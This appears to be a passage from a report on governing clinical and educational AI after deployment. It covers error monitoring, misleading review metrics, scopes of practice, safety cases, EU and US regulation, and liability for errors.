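A large organisation also notices changes sooner. Suppose an AI gets 2% of cases wrong and a hospital checks 500 cases a week. It should expect about ten errors a week, and chance alone will rarely produce 20. If the error rate doubles, about half of all weeks will have 20 or more, so the hospital will probably notice within a fortnight. A doctor who sees 25 of these cases a week would go from one error every two weeks to one a week, and would need 20 weeks to see as many cases as the hospital checks in one. (Most participants in the heart-sound experiment missed a far steeper decline.)

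*A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* (Yang, Liu and Liu, 2026) uses the term "silent failure" for a system that seems to work normally while its usefulness declines. Hospitals traditionally learn about faulty products from incident reports, which begin with a recognisable event such as an injury. A gradual decline may go on for a long time before it causes such an event. Yang and colleagues therefore want minimum standards for how hospitals detect such changes, how often they report them, and what they do in response.

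Hospitals and developers each have only part of the information. The hospital can find out what happened to its patients, but it may have too few from any one group to spot a pattern. The developer can compare many hospitals but often won't learn how the patients fared. The same applies to schools and tutoring companies. A single school may have only three pupils who are new to the language of instruction, so a fault that affects such pupils would be much easier for a school district to find.

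### How much monitoring takes place

Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch.

Yesil concludes that monitoring after launch was "entirely absent". This is too strong, because a project may have had a monitoring mechanism that its paper didn't mention, particularly if the paper was mostly about development. The sample of 12 is also small. Even if it were random, the formula behind the rule of three gives an upper limit of 22% for the share of deployments with such a mechanism. The result is still worrying, since people who had set up a good monitoring system would probably have wanted to describe it.

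Hospitals will find little advice on monitoring clinical AI. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, a scoping review, found 39 sources on monitoring. A third were opinion papers or narrative reviews and another third were simulations. The only guideline offered limited help with choosing measures and statistical methods.

The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (2026) reports that Australia's medical products regulator spent a year talking to the companies that sell AI scribes, then announced action against some of them. The regulator had found inadequate monitoring, a lack of transparency and scope creep. A scribe that begins to suggest diagnoses, for example, is riskier than the one the clinic agreed to use.

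### What to record, and how it can mislead

Most of the useful figures are easy for software to collect, but each has more than one explanation.

| Record | Reassuring explanation of a change | Worrying explanation of the same change |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer overrides | The AI has improved | Reviewers have stopped looking |
| Fewer edits | Drafts need less correction | Reviewers have got used to the AI's style and its omissions |
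| Fewer escalations | The AI can handle more cases | The AI has become overconfident |
| Less time per review | The screen is clearer, or reviewers are more practised | Reviewers are skimming |
| Smaller gap in outcomes between groups | The group that was behind has caught up | The other group has got worse |

The formula for joint accuracy shows how badly the override rate can mislead. If the AI's accuracy is a, and the reviewer corrects a share c of its errors and overrides a share f of its right answers, the override rate is af + (1 − a)c. If the AI is 90% accurate, a reviewer who corrects 60% of its errors and overrides 5% of its right answers overrides 10.5% of all outputs. The next table gives two possible reasons why that rate might later fall to 7.2%.

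| | At launch | The AI improves | The reviewer pays less attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI accuracy | 90% | 96% | 90% |
| Errors corrected | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Right answers overridden | 5% | 5% | 3.6% |
| Override rate | 10.5% | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| Final accuracy | 91.5% | 93.6% | 90.8% |

A manager who sees only the override rate can't tell whether the AI has improved or the reviewer has become less attentive. The hospital could find out by asking a second clinician to judge a random sample of the accepted outputs without knowing the first reviewer's decisions. In a sample of 400, about 7 would be wrong if the AI had improved and about 26 if the reviewer had become less attentive, compared with 18 at launch. Checking 400 outputs takes time, but a hospital could do it twice a year.

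It is worth keeping a record of each case where staff and the AI disagree, as well as counting them. An NHS trust did this when it introduced software that detects fractures, and its study of the disagreements became one of the main sources for the checklist in *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps*. A later scan or return visit often shows whether the clinician or the AI was correct about a fracture. Similarly, a school could keep the essays on which the teacher and the AI differed by more than one grade, and have a second teacher mark them.

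Time per review is the least reliable of these records. The clock may run while the doctor is on the phone, and if managers use the figure to judge staff, people will leave the screen open longer. Outcomes matter most, but they take time to appear and are hard to interpret. If pupils with dyslexia do worse than their classmates after a school introduces an AI tutor, the school needs to know how large the gap was before. If there are only eight such pupils, one or two bad days could explain the difference.

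### A written scope of practice

Professions limit what their members may do. A nurse, for example, may give certain drugs but not prescribe them, regardless of ability. Liu and Liu, whose scale of clinical autonomy runs from A0 to A4, apply the same idea to software by proposing an "automation scope of practice", a record of what the AI may do in a particular task and under which conditions.

*Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* sets out how a hospital could write one. The hospital first divides the work into small tasks, such as summarising a record or reviewing medication. It then gives each task a tier, based on the clinical risk, how easily somebody can verify the output, how urgent the task is and how much it depends on a doctor's judgement of the situation. Tier 0 is for tasks that a doctor must lead, and tier 1 includes drafting documents. Triggers such as irreversible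 harm or high uncertainty call for closer review. Finally, the hospital decides who may act on the output and who must supervise.

For the speech-therapy tool that picks a boy's next exercise, the record might look like this.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Permitted | Choose and start exercises for the "r" sound from the therapists' bank |
| Not permitted | Change the target sound or write new exercises |
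| Conditions | A therapist has seen the child in the past two weeks |
| Regular check | The lead therapist judges 40 of the tool's choices each month |
| Lower to A2 | The lead therapist disagrees with five or more of the 40 |
| Suspend | The developer changes the scoring model, or a child spends a week practising the wrong sound |
| Restore | A new check of 100 choices, signed by the lead therapist |

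The tool normally works at A3, starting exercises without approval. If the lead therapist disagrees with six choices in March, the tool drops to A2, and a therapist must then accept each exercise before it starts. If the developer replaces the scoring model in April, the tool stops choosing exercises but can still record the boy's practice.

The threshold of five is a compromise. If the therapist would disagree with 5% of the choices in the long run, the check would lower the permission by chance in about one month in 20. If the tool got worse and the rate rose to 15%, the check would catch the decline in about three of every four months. A threshold of three would catch more declines but cause many more false alarms.

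Lowering the tool's permission also creates more work for therapists. If 60 children use the tool and each needs three new exercises a week, the therapists will have 180 new decisions to make each week. Unless the clinic has planned for this, the children will wait for their exercises or the therapists will approve them without checking them, in which case the clinic will not actually be operating at A2.

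### A safety case for each permission

The safety case gives the reasons for the permission granted by the scope of practice. *Artificial intelligence in health care*, a 2020 paper on accountability, describes a safety case as a reasoned argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Writing the argument down exposes assumptions that people had been making without noticing.

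The speech clinic might claim that the tool can safely pick exercises for children aged five to eight. It could argue that the tool scores the "r" sound about as well as a therapist does, and that a poor choice does little harm because a therapist sees the results within a week. The first point needs test data. If the developer tested the tool only on adults, the clinic has no evidence for it, and anyone who reads the safety case will see that. The second point depends on the therapist's review, so it fails whenever the therapist goes on holiday without a replacement.

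Liu and Liu say the safety case should use evidence from where the system is used and list the remaining risks. The hospital should withhold, lower or suspend the permission when a condition that supports it no longer holds. The University of York's guidance also recommends that, when a handover between AI and staff goes wrong, an organisation consider what incidents and near misses mean for its safety case.

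*Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* points out that an unchanged system can become unsuitable for autonomous use as a patient's condition changes. It therefore recommends criteria for reducing, renewing and ending the AI's authority over an individual patient. If the boy gets an ear infection and can't hear the difference between "r" and "w", the tool should stop choosing his exercises but may keep choosing everyone else's.

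In its October 2026 framework, the American Medical Association similarly states that AI agents must earn clinical authority through evidence (Bruce, 2026, *AMA*).

Nobody has yet shown that these documents make care safer. Liu and Liu illustrate their proposals by applying them to existing systems and invented scenarios, and they call for independent evaluation of the burden and the effects on care. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their governance framework could lead to too much documentation. The developers who usually write safety cases have an interest in the conclusion. A small clinic may copy the supplier's safety case and lose most of the benefit of thinking it through. The idea is most convincing for tasks at A3, where no one approves each case and safety depends largely on the written limits. Half a page would be enough for a tool that only suggests wording to a teacher.

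### European law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems, such as hospitals and schools, to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The Act uses different criteria to classify AI as high-risk in education and medicine. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses, which in education include deciding on admissions, evaluating what students have learned, assessing the level of education someone should receive and detecting cheating in tests. The list covers an AI that marks final essays but may not cover one that explains fractions, unless it also evaluates pupils in a way that steers their learning. Medical software mostly counts as high-risk because it is a medical device that an outside body has to assess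 under EU device law.

These duties do not apply yet. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed those for Annex III uses by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The deadline for AI in products covered by other safety laws, such as medical devices, is now August 2028. The oversight duties for Annex III uses are otherwise unchanged. Since August 2026, however, the Act has required providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, which affects chatbots that talk directly to patients or students.

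In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the reform mostly bought time. Those who think the Act is too weak could also object to the delay, since schools may use AI for grading for another year before Article 14 applies. Wery (2026) explains in *IA : que prévoit l’accord sur la simplification du règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle ?* that the May 2026 deal on the reform also removed some double regulation. This may matter to companies whose products fall under several EU laws.

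### American law

In the United States, the FDA's guidance of January 2026 mainly concerns which decision-support software the agency regulates as a medical device. In 2016, Congress set four conditions that software must meet to be exempt from this regulation. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, must support a health professional's decisions, and must let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations. The last condition is meant to ensure that professionals don't have to rely mainly on the software.

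This condition applies to the product and doesn't oblige any doctor to carry out the review. A company can meet it by displaying the guideline and the test results behind a recommendation, even if most doctors never open them. The condition is still useful because doctors can check a recommendation they doubt. But it can't replace monitoring, since doctors in the experiments with planted errors often missed mistakes they could have checked.

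Even software that the FDA regulates often reaches patients with little evidence of how it affects their health. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device the agency had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. The searches may have missed some trials, and a program that sharpens images has little need for a mortality study. But hospitals will still have to learn most of what they want to know about these products after buying them.

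Some states reserve particular decisions for people. An Illinois law of August 2025 bars licensed therapists from letting AI make therapeutic decisions independently or communicate therapeutically with clients. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it. In this report's terms, Illinois requires case-by-case approval for plans and forbids delegated action in therapy. A California law in force since January 2025 bars health insurers from using AI to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A doctor or another qualified professional must make those decisions. Insurers may still automate approvals, which is sensible if wrongly refusing care does more harm than wrongly paying for it.

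Neither law does much to define a proper review. Utah, which waived some of its rules for an AI that renews prescriptions, has now drafted a definition. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), the draft of 24 November requires a licensed provider to evaluate "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient. This is close to the case-specific authorisation that Liu and Liu require at A2. The draft also separates assistive systems, which take no clinical action without a provider's decision, from those that act first under a written protocol and those that work without meaningful review. The draft is not yet a bill, and the state is still asking for comments.

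### Liability for errors that nobody could have caught

Many doctors object that these rules make them responsible for mistakes they had no real chance of noticing. The law requires a human reviewer, but a hospital may assign that reviewer 40 drafts an hour, and the reviewer is still the person on record if one of them harms a patient.

In principle, negligence law should already protect a doctor who misses an error that no competent doctor could have spotted. A patient who sues generally has to show that the care fell below a reasonable standard, and a bad outcome alone isn't enough.

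In practice, this protection is uncertain. An error looks obvious in hindsight, and the software's log will show that the doctor had the transcript open and pressed "approve". It is also unclear how a court should use the experiments. Doctors in the simulation with drafted messages missed two thirds of the planted errors, so missing one was normal, but a judge could decide that normal checking isn't good enough. Overriding the AI also carries legal risk, as with the specialist who disagreed with the tool about a thyroid lump.

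The patient may also have nobody to claim compensation from if the doctor acted reasonably, the hospital bought an approved product and the developer warned that a doctor must check everything. Agyei calls gaps in the assignment of responsibility an "accountability vacuum", but stresses that the law isn't wholly absent. Agyei also distinguishes legal liability from professional accountability, institutional governance and regulatory oversight. A doctor might owe no damages but still have to explain the decision to a professional body, and the hospital might have to change its workload even if it wins in court.

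One reply is to divide responsibility. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports that a new brief from the American Medical Association gives doctors, developers and health care organisations distinct duties. The association represents doctors, so it has an interest in sharing the blame, but its argument can be judged on its merits. In the UK, a national commission concluded in September that professionals need clarity about their responsibilities when they use AI, according to Bone (2026), in *Clarity on AI responsibilities in healthcare needed, National Commission says*. Utah's draft would hold the company behind a clinical AI system responsible as a provider and would not shield it from malpractice claims.

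Another reply is that doctors should keep some liability because it gives them a reason to check. This is persuasive for errors that a careful reader would catch, such as a dose ten times too high, but it makes little sense for an omission that nothing on the screen reveals, because worrying about liability would not help the doctor find it.

The fairest approach would be to hold people and institutions responsible for what they could have prevented. If an AI scribe writes that a patient takes insulin and the patient has just told the doctor otherwise, the doctor should catch it. If the scribe leaves out allergies whenever there is an interpreter, the hospital is the first that could notice the pattern, and it should answer for the harm if it never looked. If several hospitals have reported the fault and the developer hasn't fixed it or warned the others, the developer should answer for it.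 By the same reasoning, when a teacher passes on a biased grade, the school system should answer for it, because it could have compared grades across groups.

Under this rule, a hospital that monitors its AI becomes responsible for acting on the faults it finds, whereas one that keeps no records can say it didn't know of any. Unless the law makes monitoring itself a duty, the more careful hospital may face the greater legal risk.
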